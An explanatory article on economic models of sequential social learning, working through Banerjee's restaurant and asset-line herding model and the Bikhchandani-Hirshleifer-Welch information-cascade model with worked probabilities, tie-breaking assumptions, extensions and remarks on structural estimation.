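# Sequential social learning: the herding models of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, and their structural estimation

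## What do models of sequential social learning describe?

In sequential social learning, people decide one after another, and each learns from the choices of those who went before. Economists who model it assume that each person has some imperfect information of her own about which option is better, and that she sees what earlier people chose but not the information they acted on. The best-known result, from 1992, is that fully rational people can all settle on the worse option, even though together they have more than enough information to find the better one. Researchers have since applied such models to investment, voting, medical practice and the spread of new products, and some have fitted them to records of real choices.

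### The two restaurants

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, introduced herding with an example supplied by an anonymous referee. Two restaurants, A and B, are next to each other, and 100 people must each choose one. Everyone knows at the outset that there is a 51 percent chance that A is better and a 49 percent chance that B is. Each person also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Of the 100 hints, 99 point to B and one points to A.

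The person whose hint favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers that hint from the choice. Her own hint favours B, so the two cancel, and she also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. She would have gone to A whichever restaurant her hint favoured, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after. All 100 eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

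This story illustrates the field's basic terms. The *state*, written θ, is H (high) if restaurant A is better and L (low) if B is. Economists also call the state a *common value* because the better restaurant is better for everyone. The *prior* is the probability that everyone gives to H before anyone has chosen, which here is 51 percent. A hint is a *private signal*, imperfect evidence that only one person sees. Its *precision*, p, is the probability that it points to the true state. Precision is above one half, or the signal would be worthless. The *social belief* is the probability of H given only the earlier choices that everyone can see. A passer-by with no signal of her own could calculate it from the queue.

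### Bayes' rule in odds form

Rational people in these models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds on H are the probability of H divided by the probability of L, and the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state is H, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is L. If A is better in state H, B is better in state L, and each signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, a signal for A has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a signal for B has a ratio of 3/7. The prior odds on A are 51/49, about 1.04. After the first person goes to A, the odds rise to 51/49 × 7/3, about 2.43, which is a probability of 71 percent. If the second person has a signal for B, she multiplies these odds by 3/7, which returns them to 51/49.

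| Who is choosing | Social belief that A is better | Belief with a signal for A | Belief with a signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 51% | 71%, goes to A | 31%, goes to B |
| Second person, after one choice of A | 71% | 85%, goes to A | 51%, goes to A |
| Anyone later, after nothing but choices of A | 71% | 85%, goes to A | 51%, goes to A |

The social belief stays at 71 percent however long the queue at A becomes. The one signal for A cancels one of the 99 for B, so someone who could see all 100 signals would multiply the prior odds on A by 3/7 ninety-eight times and put the odds against A at roughly 10³⁶ to one.

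An unlucky start can send the line to the wrong restaurant even when the signals are split less extremely than 99 to 1. If B is truly better and p = 0.7, the first person gets a misleading signal three times in ten, and the whole line then goes to A. If she goes to B, the second person follows her own signal. A second choice of B settles the line on B, while a choice of A brings the odds back to 51/49 and the process restarts. Overall, the line ends at the wrong restaurant about 38 percent of the time when B is better and 11 percent of the time when A is, or 24 percent on average. A person who relied on her signal alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time. Copying therefore helps the people who do it, but it fails to use the information in the queue, since 100 pooled signals of this quality would mislead less than once in ten thousand times.

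Banerjee traces the problem to the second person's choice. If she had been someone who always followed her own signal, she would have gone to B, the third person would have known why, and everyone from the third person on would have gone to B too. Choosing A is reasonable for her because it is her better bet. But she does not consider what later people could have learned from her, and they are worse off. An *information externality* is this loss to later agents when someone's choice reveals little or nothing of what she knew. Banerjee calls it the "herd externality".

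### Cascades and herds

From the second person on, everyone in the example is in an *information cascade*, a situation in which an agent's best choice is the same whatever her private signal says. They also form a *herd*, a run of agents who, from some point on, all make the same choice. Identical agents who enter a cascade will form a herd, but Vives (2009) stresses in *Learning from others and herding* that a herd can also form without a cascade. This happens in a model by Gale that Vives retells. Agents decide in turn whether to invest in a project whose payoff is the sum of everyone's signals, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. The first agent invests if her signal is above 0. If she invests, the second invests if hers is above −1/2, and after two investments the third invests if hers is above −3/4. Each investment lowers the threshold for the next agent, but a low enough signal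 would still stop her. If no agent receives such a signal, everyone invests and there is a herd, but no cascade, because each agent's choice still depended on her own signal.

In the restaurant example, private signals cannot shift the odds by more than a factor of 7/3, so one earlier choice is enough to outweigh any of them. Theorists call beliefs *bounded* if no private signal can be arbitrarily strong evidence, and *unbounded* if some can. With unbounded beliefs, there is always a chance that the next person's signal will be strong enough for them to go against the crowd.

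### Other reasons for acting alike

People also act alike for reasons other than learning from others' choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists sanctions on deviants, payoffs that rise when others make the same choice, a preference for conformity, and communication, in which early users explain the benefits to later ones.

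The most familiar of these is rising payoffs, where an option becomes worth more as more people choose it. Driving on the right is best where others drive on the right, and a video format is worth more when many people own it. In the restaurant example, the crowd changes only what people believe about a restaurant's worth. A convention becomes harder to overturn with each person who joins it, but a cascade does not, because later arrivals add no information. Suppose that fifty people have gone to A and a newspaper then prints a review in favour of B that is exactly as reliable as one private signal. The odds that A is better drop from 2.43 to 51/49, and the fifty-first person goes back to following her own signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch regard this fragility as the main thing their theory explains that older theories do not.

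Concern for reputation can also produce imitation. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who mimic other managers' investments and ignore their own information because the labour market is judging their ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) explain the mechanism in a comment on that paper. Able managers receive informative signals about a project and others receive noise, and no manager knows which type she is. The market judges each manager by her choice and the project's outcome. Suppose the project is good with probability 60 percent, gains 1 if good and loses 3 if bad. One manager has revealed a good signal by investing, and the next has a bad signal. The two signals cancel, so the probability is 60 percent again. The expected profit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so an owner with this information would not invest. But the manager wants to look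 right, and investing has a 60 percent chance of looking right. If the market took her choice as an honest report of her signal, she would invest to hide the bad one, so in equilibrium her choice carries no information about her signal.

Scharfstein and Stein had argued that reputational herding occurs only if able managers tend to make the same errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that it generally occurs without that condition. The original model needed the condition only because of a special assumption about the prior. They also find that in the simplest setting, with independent two-valued signals and suitably chosen payoffs, reputational herding and herding on information lead to the same choices, so in that case observed choices alone can't distinguish the two.

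People can want to conform because they care about status. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who care about what others infer about their dispositions from their actions. When status matters enough to them, many people follow one rigid standard of behaviour despite having quite different tastes, but no conformity appears when status matters little. This explanation does not require anyone to be uncertain about which option is better.

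Banerjee sees no contradiction between these explanations and the informational one, and real cases surely mix them. The informational explanation is worth studying by itself because it needs few assumptions. Diners can still follow one another into the wrong restaurant even if they keep the whole benefit of their choice, have no employer to impress and do not care what others think.

### Common and private values

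The example also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Often an option also has a *private value*, a part of its worth that differs from person to person. The general quality of a donated kidney matters to every patient offered it, but how well the tissue matches depends on the patient. Private values make earlier choices harder to interpret, since a diner may have picked A because they love its cuisine, rather than because of any hint about its quality.

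In the long run, though, differences in taste can help agents learn the state. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006), in *Social learning with private and common values*, study agents whose payoff depends on the state and on a preference that only they observe. Under weak conditions, the sequence of choices reveals the state as the number of agents grows. If tastes vary widely enough, some agents remain close to indifferent and choose according to their signals, so choices keep carrying information.

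### Why estimate a model?

A researcher looking for herding in real data can see what each person chose, and perhaps in what order, but not the signals they received. Often the data also omit the state, such as how good the restaurant really was. The state is then an *unobserved common value*, which the agents did not know when they chose and the data do not contain. If a hundred people in a row choose restaurant A, they may have ignored their signals, but they may equally have all received signals favoring A or read the same review. Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, raise this objection to earlier studies of fund managers, which measured how much the managers' trades clustered. Trades would also cluster if the managers reacted in the same way to public announcements.

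Measures of clustering are *reduced-form evidence*, statistical patterns that a researcher obtains without a full model of how agents decide. *Structural estimation* begins with such a model. The researcher specifies how an agent weighs her signal against earlier choices, then estimates unknown quantities such as p by finding the values that best fit the recorded choices. Data could contradict even the restaurant model. With equally strong signals and identical tastes, nobody ever leaves an established queue, so if many people did, it would show that signals differ in strength, that tastes differ, or that people make mistakes.

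Low and Meghir (2017), in *The Use of Structural Models in Econometrics*, see the analysis of untried policies as the main benefit of structural models. With an estimated model, a researcher can run a *counterfactual simulation* to estimate, for instance, how many diners would have found the better restaurant if the first ten had not been able to see one another. The answer depends on the model's assumptions. If diners are actually following fashion, a researcher whose model allows only for learning will attribute the effects of fashion to learning.

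### Three papers of 1992

Banerjee's paper appeared in August 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published theirs in October and credited Banerjee with reaching the idea independently. In *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, Welch (1992) applied cascades to companies that sell their first public shares to one investor after another. Such offerings should succeed or fail quickly, and an issuer may set the price low enough to rule out failure.

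Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) write in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that what Banerjee calls herding is essentially what the other two papers call a cascade. They prefer "cascade" because "herding" has so many other meanings. Neeman and Orosel use "herding" only when agents act identically and independently of their signals, whereas Vives takes the usual meaning to be simply that agents take the same action. For Cipriani and Guarino, a trader herds when he trades against his own private information. By that definition, a diner who has a signal for A and joins the queue at A is not herding. She is still in a cascade, because she would have joined the same queue with the opposite signal.

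Banerjee used the restaurant example only to introduce the argument. In the paper's formal model, the options are points on a line, and exactly one is correct. Banerjee concedes that this setting is less natural but finds a general result easier to derive in it.

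## How does Banerjee's model lead people to copy one another?

In Banerjee's model, each number from 0 to 1 stands for an asset, and N people try to find the only one that pays, called i*. Anyone who chooses i* receives the same reward z, however many others choose it. Everyone else receives nothing, however close their choice was to i*. At the outset, every number is equally likely to be i*.

Each person gets a signal with probability α. A signal points to a single number, and with probability β that number is i*. A false signal is a random draw from the whole line and contains no information, but the person who gets it cannot tell it from a true one. A signal can be worth following even if β is below one half, unlike the precision p in the restaurant example, because a number picked without a signal is almost certain to be wrong. People choose one at a time, in a random order, and cannot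 wait. Each sees all the earlier choices but does not know which of those people had signals. Suppose, as a running example, that α and β are both 1/2. Then half of the people have signals, and a quarter have true ones.

### Three assumptions about ties

People in this model are often exactly indifferent between two choices, and the outcome depends on what they then do. Banerjee assumes the following:

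- **Assumption A.** Someone with no signal chooses 0 if nobody before her has chosen anything else.
- **Assumption B.** Someone who is indifferent between her own signal and another person's choice follows her signal.
- **Assumption C.** Someone who is indifferent between several earlier choices follows the highest number.

Banerjee chose each of these assumptions to minimize herding. Under Assumption A, a choice of 0 shows that the chooser knows nothing, so nobody later mistakes a guess for information. Assumption B makes people reveal their signals whenever they lose nothing by doing so. Without it, almost everyone could follow the first person in equilibrium. If the second person joins the first whatever her signal, the third learns nothing from her and faces the same tie. In the running example, if everyone always followed the first informed person, the line would miss i* half the time,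 compared with a third of the time under Banerjee's assumptions. Under Assumption C, people without signals copy only the highest number, so a second choice of any lower number must come from someone with a signal of her own.

### The first three people

The first person follows her signal if she has one and otherwise chooses 0. The second person copies the first if she has no signal. If she has a signal, she follows it when the first person chose 0. If the first person chose a nonzero number x and the second has a signal for a different number y, she knows that x came from a signal as good as hers. She is therefore indifferent between x and y, and by Assumption B she chooses y.

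If her signal is also for x, she can be certain that x is correct. Two independent draws from a continuous range have zero probability of being the same number, so two signals can agree only if both are true. The same reasoning applies to everyone later in the queue, because every choice other than 0 traces back to somebody's signal. Anyone whose signal matches an earlier choice should therefore follow it, even if many others have chosen something else.

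A third person with a signal follows it if her predecessors disagree or if either of them chose 0. If both chose the same option x and her signal is for a different option y, she should abandon her signal. Banerjee proves this lemma by comparing how likely the situation is if x is correct with how likely it is if y is correct.

If x is correct, the first person had a true signal, which has probability αβ. The second person either had a true signal as well or had none and copied, and the third person's signal is false. Multiplying these probabilities gives

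α³β²(1 − β) + α²β(1 − β)(1 − α).

If y is correct, the third person's signal is true and the first person's was false. The second person must have had no signal, since a false one would have led her somewhere other than x. This gives

α²β(1 − β)(1 − α).

The second expression is also the last term of the first, so x is always more likely than y to be correct. The odds of x against y are 1 + αβ/(1 − α) to 1, or 3 to 2 in the running example. The first and third people's signals cancel, but the second person's choice favors x, because she would have joined the first person with no signal or a true one if x is correct, but only with no signal if x is wrong.

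The third person cannot be sure that x is correct, since both signals may be false. In the running example, the probabilities are 3/7 for x, 2/7 for y and 2/7 for neither. She chooses x even though it is probably wrong, because every alternative is less likely to be correct. She and everyone after her are in an information cascade, and all of them choose x. If one of the later people has a signal for x, she knows that the crowd is right, but she cannot pass this on because her choice looks the same as everyone else's.

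### The rule for everyone else

The same reasoning gives a rule that everyone after the first person follows, whatever the values of α and β. A person whose signal matches an earlier choice always follows her signal. For everyone else, the rule depends on the earlier choices other than 0.

| Earlier choices | Someone with no signal chooses | Someone whose signal matches no earlier choice chooses |
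|---|---|---|
| None except 0 | 0 | Her signal |
| One or more numbers, each chosen once | The highest of them | Her signal |
| Only the highest number chosen more than once | The highest number | The highest number |
| A lower number chosen more than once | That lower number | That lower number |

Suppose that i* is 0.3. The first person has a true signal and chooses 0.3, the second has a false signal and chooses 0.8, and the third has no signal and copies the higher number. The fourth person sees two people at 0.8 and joins them whatever her signal, unless it is for 0.3. The crowd at 0.8 grows until someone with a true signal sees that it matches the first person's choice and chooses 0.3. Everyone after her sees a repeated choice below the highest number, infers that it must be correct and follows. If the first person had also been wrong, later true signals would have matched no earlier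 choice. The people who received them would have ignored them and joined the herd, which would have stayed at 0.8 permanently.

### The chance that nobody is right

Whether anyone in a long line ever chooses i* therefore depends on a short stretch near its start, from the first person who has a signal to the first person after her who has none. If nobody in that stretch has a true signal, no one will ever choose i*.

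The first informed person is wrong with probability 1 − β. The next person has no signal with probability 1 − α, which ends the stretch, or has a false signal with probability α(1 − β), which prolongs it by one. Adding up all the possible lengths gives

(1 − β)(1 − α)[1 + α(1 − β) + α²(1 − β)² + …] = (1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)].

N does not appear in this expression, so a larger population does not lower the probability of a wrong herd. In the running example, that probability is one third. It rises to 82 percent if only one signal in ten is true. If signals are right half the time but nine people in ten have one, it falls to 9 percent, and it would be zero if everyone had one. Wrong herds in this model start when people without a signal copy someone who seems to have one.

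If people could not see one another's choices, at least one person in a large group would almost certainly find i*. With 20 people, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. But on average only a quarter of them would be right. When people can see earlier choices, two thirds of the time nearly everyone in a long line ends up right. Copying raises the average person's chances considerably, but it carries a one-in-three risk that the whole population misses i*. Banerjee also notes that the outcome would be volatile if the same population played repeatedly, because the signals of the first few people decide where the crowd forms. He suggests that this may help explain sudden changes of fashion and the excess volatility of asset prices.

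### Hiding the first choices

To show how much better people could do, Banerjee describes a different rule, D*. Until someone repeats a predecessor's number, people with a signal follow it, and people without one pick a number that nobody has picked. After that, everyone picks the repeated number. Under D*, the first repeated choice can come only from two true signals, so it identifies i* with certainty. In the running example, the probability that at least two of 20 people have true signals is 98 percent. On average, only six people choose wrongly before the second true signal arrives, however long the line is.

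Nobody would follow D* out of self-interest, since a person without a signal does better by copying than by picking at random. Banerjee shows that suitable incentives could enforce it. One scheme heavily punishes anyone who copies a choice that turns out to be wrong, so that people copy only when they are sure.

A simpler way to get much of the same benefit is to have the first n people choose without seeing anyone else's choice, then let everyone after them see all earlier choices. The first n people follow their signals if they have them and otherwise guess, so any two who agree must be right. In the running example, with a population of 1,000 and n = 20, about five of the first 20 people choose correctly. The other 980 find i* at least 98 percent of the time. On average, at least 960 people are right, compared with at most 667 in the ordinary equilibrium.

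This is the basis for the claim that people might agree beforehand to have information withheld from some of them. Before they know their places in line, each has about a 96 percent chance of success under the arrangement and at most a 67 percent chance without it. Once they know their places, those near the end of the group denied information would rather see the earlier choices. The gain also requires a large population. With only two people, withholding information can't improve on the ordinary equilibrium.

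Hiding early choices also helps in theory when there are only two options. Fiore and Morone (2007), in *A Simple Note on Informational Cascades*, calculate that with 100 people and signals that are right 75 percent of the time, hiding the choices of the first ten from one another raises the probability of a correct cascade from 81 to 97 percent. They also ran an experiment with two groups of ten economics students, and each group played 20 rounds. Students chose correctly 76 percent of the time when the first four could not see earlier choices, and 60 percent of the time when everyone could. Part of this difference is due to luck, because the first student's signal was right in 16 of the 20 rounds in the group with hidden choices but in only 9 of 20 in the other.

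In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) find a limit to what hiding information can do. They use a more demanding standard, which requires the expected number of wrong choices in an endless line of people to stay finite. Their model has two options and unbounded beliefs, with very strong signals occurring at a regular rate. If people who see every earlier choice fail the standard, no policy about which choices to disclose can make them meet it. People disregard their own signals when information about the crowd is precise, and they make more mistakes when it is vague. Subsidies for going against the crowd can make people meet the standard. The planner must be able to offer them without limit, but few people take them up, so the amount paid can be as small as the planner likes.

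### Banerjee's extensions

Banerjee considers whether rewards for originality would stop people from herding. In academia, most of the credit goes to whoever is first. If the first person to choose i* receives z₁ and everyone else who chooses it receives a smaller amount z₂, people with signals follow them for longer, but they still join the herd once more than some number k* of people have chosen the highest option. In the running example, the third person has odds of 3 to 2, so she still joins two others if the later reward is more than two thirds of the first. Each additional person who joins while still free to use her own signal multiplies the odds by another 3/2. Even if the first reward is ten times the later one, the herd starts once seven people have made the same choice.

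Patents look like a reward that society created to prevent herding. Banerjee thinks society won't always create such rewards, even where herding is very harmful, because they are expensive to administer and sometimes hard to imagine, as with restaurants. Herding increases when an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it, and if this effect is very strong, everyone chooses the same option.

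Other extensions concern what people know and when they act. People need to see only how many chose each option, not the order of the choices, because Assumption C refers to the highest-numbered option rather than the latest choice. The results are similar if signals come in a few clearly different qualities. If signals were costly to obtain, Banerjee expects more herding, because people would rely on others to pay for them. The analysis is more complicated when people can choose when to act. If waiting greatly reduces payoffs, the game resembles the original. If waiting has little effect on payoffs, Banerjee finds cases where some uninformed people move before some informed ones, even though they could wait to learn from them, and the outcome is still inefficient.

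### How much depends on the assumptions?

Without Assumption A, the best decision depends on α, on β and on a person's place in line, as Allsopp and Hey (1999) show in *Two Experiments to Test a Model of Herd Behaviour*. If the first person may have been guessing, the third has less reason to trust the first two when they agree. In the running example, the odds that their option is right, rather than the one her own signal points to, drop from 3:2 to 1:2, so she should follow her signal. With α = 3/4 and β = 1/4 she should still join them. Allsopp and Hey do not solve the model in general without the assumption, but for groups of seven they predict more wrong herds without it in all four settings they examine. Morone (2008), in *Simple model of herd behaviour, a comment*, also finds that strategies depend on α and β when the tie-breaking rules change. Only wrong herds can then be reversed,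 but the overall probability of herding changes little.

The all-or-nothing reward matters even more. Vives calls these payoffs "degenerate" because a near miss earns nothing. Suppose instead that people lose the square of their distance from i*, with the rest of the model unchanged, so they choose their best estimate of it. In the running example, someone with no signal chooses 0.5. Someone with a signal for 0.8 gives equal weight to 0.8 and the middle of the line, and chooses 0.65. The next person can infer that signal from the choice of 0.65. If her own signal is for 0.3, she chooses the average of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, about 0.53, which also reveals her signal. Every signal therefore becomes public, and i* is known as soon as two signals agree.

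Banerjee compares his model with one in which people take turns estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Their estimates converge on the truth because each choice reveals everything the chooser knew. In his own model, a choice reveals less because people make the same choice over a wide range of beliefs. For example, the third person chooses option x whether she thinks it has a 43 percent chance of being correct or is certain that it is correct.

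A continuous range of options therefore does not rule out herding. Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, generalizes this to models with two states. If every change in belief changes the best action, people eventually learn the state, however weak their signals are. If the best action for someone who is certain is also best for someone who is nearly certain, people can be sure of learning the state only if beliefs are unbounded. Suppose people must state the probability of H and lose the square of their error. They reveal exactly what they believe. But if the highest answer allowed is 3/4, everyone whose belief is above 3/4 gives the same answer, and a cascade can start there even though the range of answers is still continuous.

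Real choices often have such gaps and limits. Banerjee's example is machines that come in only a few sizes. Investors who can vary how much they put in should reveal more of what they know. In *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002), herds of investment disappear when investors can vary the amount but must act in a fixed order. The herds return when investors can also choose when to act, because delay is costly and at some point they would rather invest on little information than wait for more.

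In Banerjee's model, two matching signals are certain to be right only because the options form a continuum. With ten options and β = 1/2, they would be right 93 percent of the time. Banerjee reports from preliminary work that a large but finite number of options gives much more complicated but otherwise quite similar results.

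## How does an information cascade start in the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch?

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published their model two months after Banerjee's. In it, people choose between two options and everyone has a signal, so nobody copies others for lack of a signal. Cascades still start, usually within the first few choices.

In the simplest version, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt or reject something, such as a new crop. Adopting costs 1/2 and brings a gain of 1 in state H and nothing in state L. The two states are initially equally likely, so a person adopts if she thinks H is more likely than L. Each person receives a private signal, either high or low, that points to the true state with probability p. She also sees all the earlier choices, but not the earlier signals.

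A high signal multiplies the odds on H by p/(1 − p), and a low signal divides them by the same amount. Someone who knows of h high signals and l low ones therefore has odds of

[p/(1 − p)]^(h − l).

The probability of H depends only on the difference between the number of high signals and the number of low ones, so eleven high signals and ten low ones give the same probability as a single high one. If p = 0.7, a lead of one high signal makes H 70 percent likely, and a lead of two makes it 84.5 percent likely.

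Because all signals are equally strong, people are often indifferent between the two choices. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an indifferent person follows her own signal, which is the easier rule to work with. In the 1992 paper, she tosses a coin.

### The first four people

The first person adopts if her signal is high and rejects if it is low, so everyone after her can infer her signal. Suppose she adopts. If the second person also has a high signal, he adopts too. If his signal is low, the two signals cancel, and he follows his own and rejects. Either way, his choice reveals his signal.

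If the first two people both adopted, the third person knows that both had high signals. Even if her own signal is low, there are two high signals and one low one, so H is still 70 percent likely. She therefore adopts whatever her signal is, which means she is in a cascade. If the first two people made different choices, their signals cancel and the third person follows her own signal, as the first person did.

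If the third person was in a cascade, the fourth learns nothing from her choice, so she faces the same decision and also adopts, as does everyone after her. If the first two people disagree, the third person's choice reveals her signal, and the fourth is in the same position as the second was. A cascade then starts with the fifth person if the third and fourth agree. Otherwise the count returns to zero.

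Everyone follows her own signal until one kind of signal outnumbers the other by two, and from then on everyone copies her predecessors. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one player leads by two points. The order of the signals can decide the result. If the first four are high, high, low, low, everyone adopts, but if they are low, low, high, high, everyone rejects.

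Newcomers only need to know the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections, not the order of past choices, so they could rely on sales figures. But once a cascade has started, the lead in adoptions keeps growing while the lead in signals that newcomers can infer from it stays at two.

### How soon do cascades start, and how often are they wrong?

The probabilities are easiest to find by taking people in pairs. A cascade has not started after 2k people only if each of the k pairs had one high and one low signal. A pair is split in this way with probability 2p(1 − p), so the probability of no cascade after 2k people is

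[2p(1 − p)]^k.

For p = 0.7, the probability that no cascade has started after k pairs of people is 0.42^k, which is 42 percent after two people, 18 percent after four and about 1 percent after ten. This probability shrinks towards zero, so a cascade is certain to start eventually.

The pair that starts the cascade has two correct signals or two incorrect ones. Two correct signals have probability p² and two incorrect ones (1 − p)², so the cascade is correct with probability

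p² / [p² + (1 − p)²],

or about 0.845 for p = 0.7. Each new pair starts a cascade with probability p² + (1 − p)². On average it therefore takes 1/[p² + (1 − p)²] pairs, and the number of people who choose before the cascade starts is

2 / [p² + (1 − p)²],

or about 3.4. This average is below four for any informative signal, because p² + (1 − p)² is always more than one half. Everyone else's information is lost to the group.

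### Tossing a coin instead

Under the 1992 rule, a second person who has a low signal and sees an adoption tosses a coin. Two adoptions could then mean two high signals, or one high signal and a coin toss that favored adoption. The Ohio State notes show that a third person with a low signal who sees two adoptions assigns H a probability of (p + 1)/3, or 57 percent for p = 0.7. She still adopts, although the probability would be 70 percent under the other rule.

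Cascades now start sooner, because a pair fails to start one only if its signals differ and the coin also comes up in favour of the second person's own signal. This has probability p(1 − p), or 21 percent, and on average a cascade starts after only 2.5 people. But it is less reliable. In state H, the first two people both adopt with probability p(p + 1)/2, and dividing this by the probability that a pair starts any cascade gives

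p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

or about 0.753. In the restaurant example, where the slight initial advantage of A settled every tie, the corresponding figure was 76 percent.

The tie-breaking rule has little effect on whether wrong cascades can happen, but a large effect on how often they do. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) treats the rule as a minor difference between versions of the model.

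| Signal precision | One person alone | Cascade, ties settled by a coin | Cascade, ties settled by own signal | Majority of 21 shared signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 82.6% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 75.3% | 84.5% | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 85.7% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 94.0% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

With p = 0.9, wrong cascades are about five times as common if indifferent people toss a coin as they are if indifferent people follow their own signals. An earlier version of the survey, in which Bikhchandani and colleagues used the coin rule, concludes that people get less than half of what they could gain from one another's information. That conclusion does not hold under the other rule. At the same p, the gain over acting alone is 40 percent of the possible gain under the coin rule and 88 percent if indifferent people follow their own signals.

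The last column shows what a group can achieve by sharing its signals. Until a cascade would have started, people who see all earlier signals make the same choices as people who see only actions. After that, those who see the signals keep learning, and a long enough run of contrary signals will change their choices. In a large group, they are almost certain to end up right. A cascade doesn't become more reliable as more people join it. With p = 0.7 and the more favourable tie-breaking rule, it is right about as often as a majority vote among five people. Cascades also improve very little on weak signals. If signals are right 51 percent of the time, cascades are right 52 percent of the time.

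### More kinds of signal

In the general model of the 1992 paper, people have the same two choices, but the gain from adopting can take several values, some above the cost and some below it. Private signals can also take several values. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that any signal can occur whatever the true gain is, so no signal is conclusive. They also assume that a higher signal is better news about the gain, and that the gain never equals the cost. Under these conditions, the probability that a cascade has started approaches one as the line gets longer.

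To see why, suppose that someone very far down the line is still not in a cascade. Then nobody before her was either, so each earlier choice revealed whether that person's signal was above or below some cutoff. With so many of these clues, she would be almost certain of the true gain. Her own signal has limited strength and could not change her decision, so she would be in a cascade after all. The condition about costs is needed because, if the gain could exactly equal the cost, people might become nearly certain that it did, and then even a weak signal could change their decision.

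Cascades usually start well before people know the truth, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch stress that they are often wrong. With several kinds of signal, two identical choices may not be enough to start one, because a third person with a strong contrary signal may still go against them. But a cascade still contains little information. The survey shows that with two equally likely states, the evidence from earlier choices never exceeds two signals of the strongest possible kind. Once it exceeds one such signal, nobody's own signal can outweigh it and a cascade starts, and the last choice before that point can add at most one more. This limit disappears if some signals can be arbitrarily strong.

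Giving people more options does not always help either. In another example from the survey, the state is 0 or 1 and people lose the square of the distance between their choice and the state. If they can choose only 0 or 1 and p = 0.7, the first person follows her signal and the process is the same as before. People late in the line lose 0.155 on average, which is the probability of a wrong cascade. If people can also choose 1/2, the first person does so whatever her signal is, because it guarantees a loss of 0.25 instead of an expected loss of 0.30. Her choice reveals nothing, so everyone after her also chooses 1/2 and loses 0.25, which for almost all of them is more than they would lose on average without the extra option.

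### How a small piece of news can end a long cascade

As in the restaurant example, one public report as reliable as a private signal is enough to end the cascade, even if a million people have adopted the crop. A negative report cuts the lead of high signals over low ones from two to one, so the next person follows her own signal and people after her can learn from her choice.

The news makes people use their own signals again. It does not directly make anyone switch, since a person with a high signal still adopts. With p = 0.7, the line ends up in a cascade of rejection 59 percent of the time if the million were wrong to adopt, but only 5 percent of the time if they were right.

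Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch make the stronger claim that even news less reliable than a single private signal can break a cascade. This is true under the coin rule, in which indifferent people choose at random. If private signals are right 70 percent of the time (p = 0.7), a contrary report that is right 57 percent of the time is enough. The claim fails if indifferent people follow their own signals, because the cascade then contains the information in two full signals, and a single report weaker than a private signal doesn't change anyone's choice.

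Once a cascade has started, everyone who has yet to choose welcomes public information, since they would learn nothing from further choices. If reports keep arriving, people eventually settle on the right option. In the 1992 paper's example of a line of 1,000 people, with p = 0.75 and ties settled by a coin flip, the line ends in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time without public reports. An average of one report over the whole line raises this to 86 percent, and ten to 98 percent. Even the possibility that the better option has changed can make people return to following their own signals.

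A better-informed person can also break a cascade. Under the own-signal rule with p = 0.7, the probability of H in a cascade of adoption is 84.5 percent. Someone whose signal is right 90 percent of the time will still reject if her signal is low. Seeing her reject lowers the probability of H to 38 percent for later people, so the next person follows their own signal. But later people must know that she is better informed. Otherwise they would treat her choice as a mistake and ignore it, because, by assumption, people in the model learn nothing from a choice that no signal could justify.

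People who refuse to copy can have the same effect without knowing more than anyone else. Peres and colleagues study a line in which each person has some chance of ignoring the crowd and following her own signal. Nobody can tell who these people are, but they go against a wrong cascade more often than a right one. If each signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, 70 percent of them go against a wrong cascade and 30 percent go against a right one, so later people can eventually tell whether the cascade is wrong by counting how many people go against it.

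It is best if only a few people ignore the crowd. If they remain a fixed share of the line, their mistakes continue forever, but if they become rare too quickly, there may be too few to correct a wrong cascade. Peres and colleagues prove that the best probability of ignoring the crowd falls in proportion to 1/t for the person in position t. With p = 0.7, this probability is about 24/t far down the line, or 2.4 percent for the thousandth person, and the chance that the person in position t chooses wrongly falls to roughly 7/t.

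### When better information makes people worse off

Experts help least when they go first, because everyone after them may ignore their own signals. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time. The second person copies the first person's choice even when his own signal points the other way, and so does everyone after him. Everyone therefore chooses correctly 71 percent of the time. If the first person's signal is right only 69 percent of the time, the second person follows his own signal, and later people learn from both choices. People late in a long line then choose correctly about 80 percent of the time.

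It might therefore be better for the least informed to choose first, but Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch doubt that this order would arise by itself. If people can choose when to act and lose something by waiting, the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting. Some institutions do make the less senior members go first. The survey mentions the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where according to the Talmud the judges voted from most junior to most senior. It says that some modern courts, such as those of the US Navy, do something similar.

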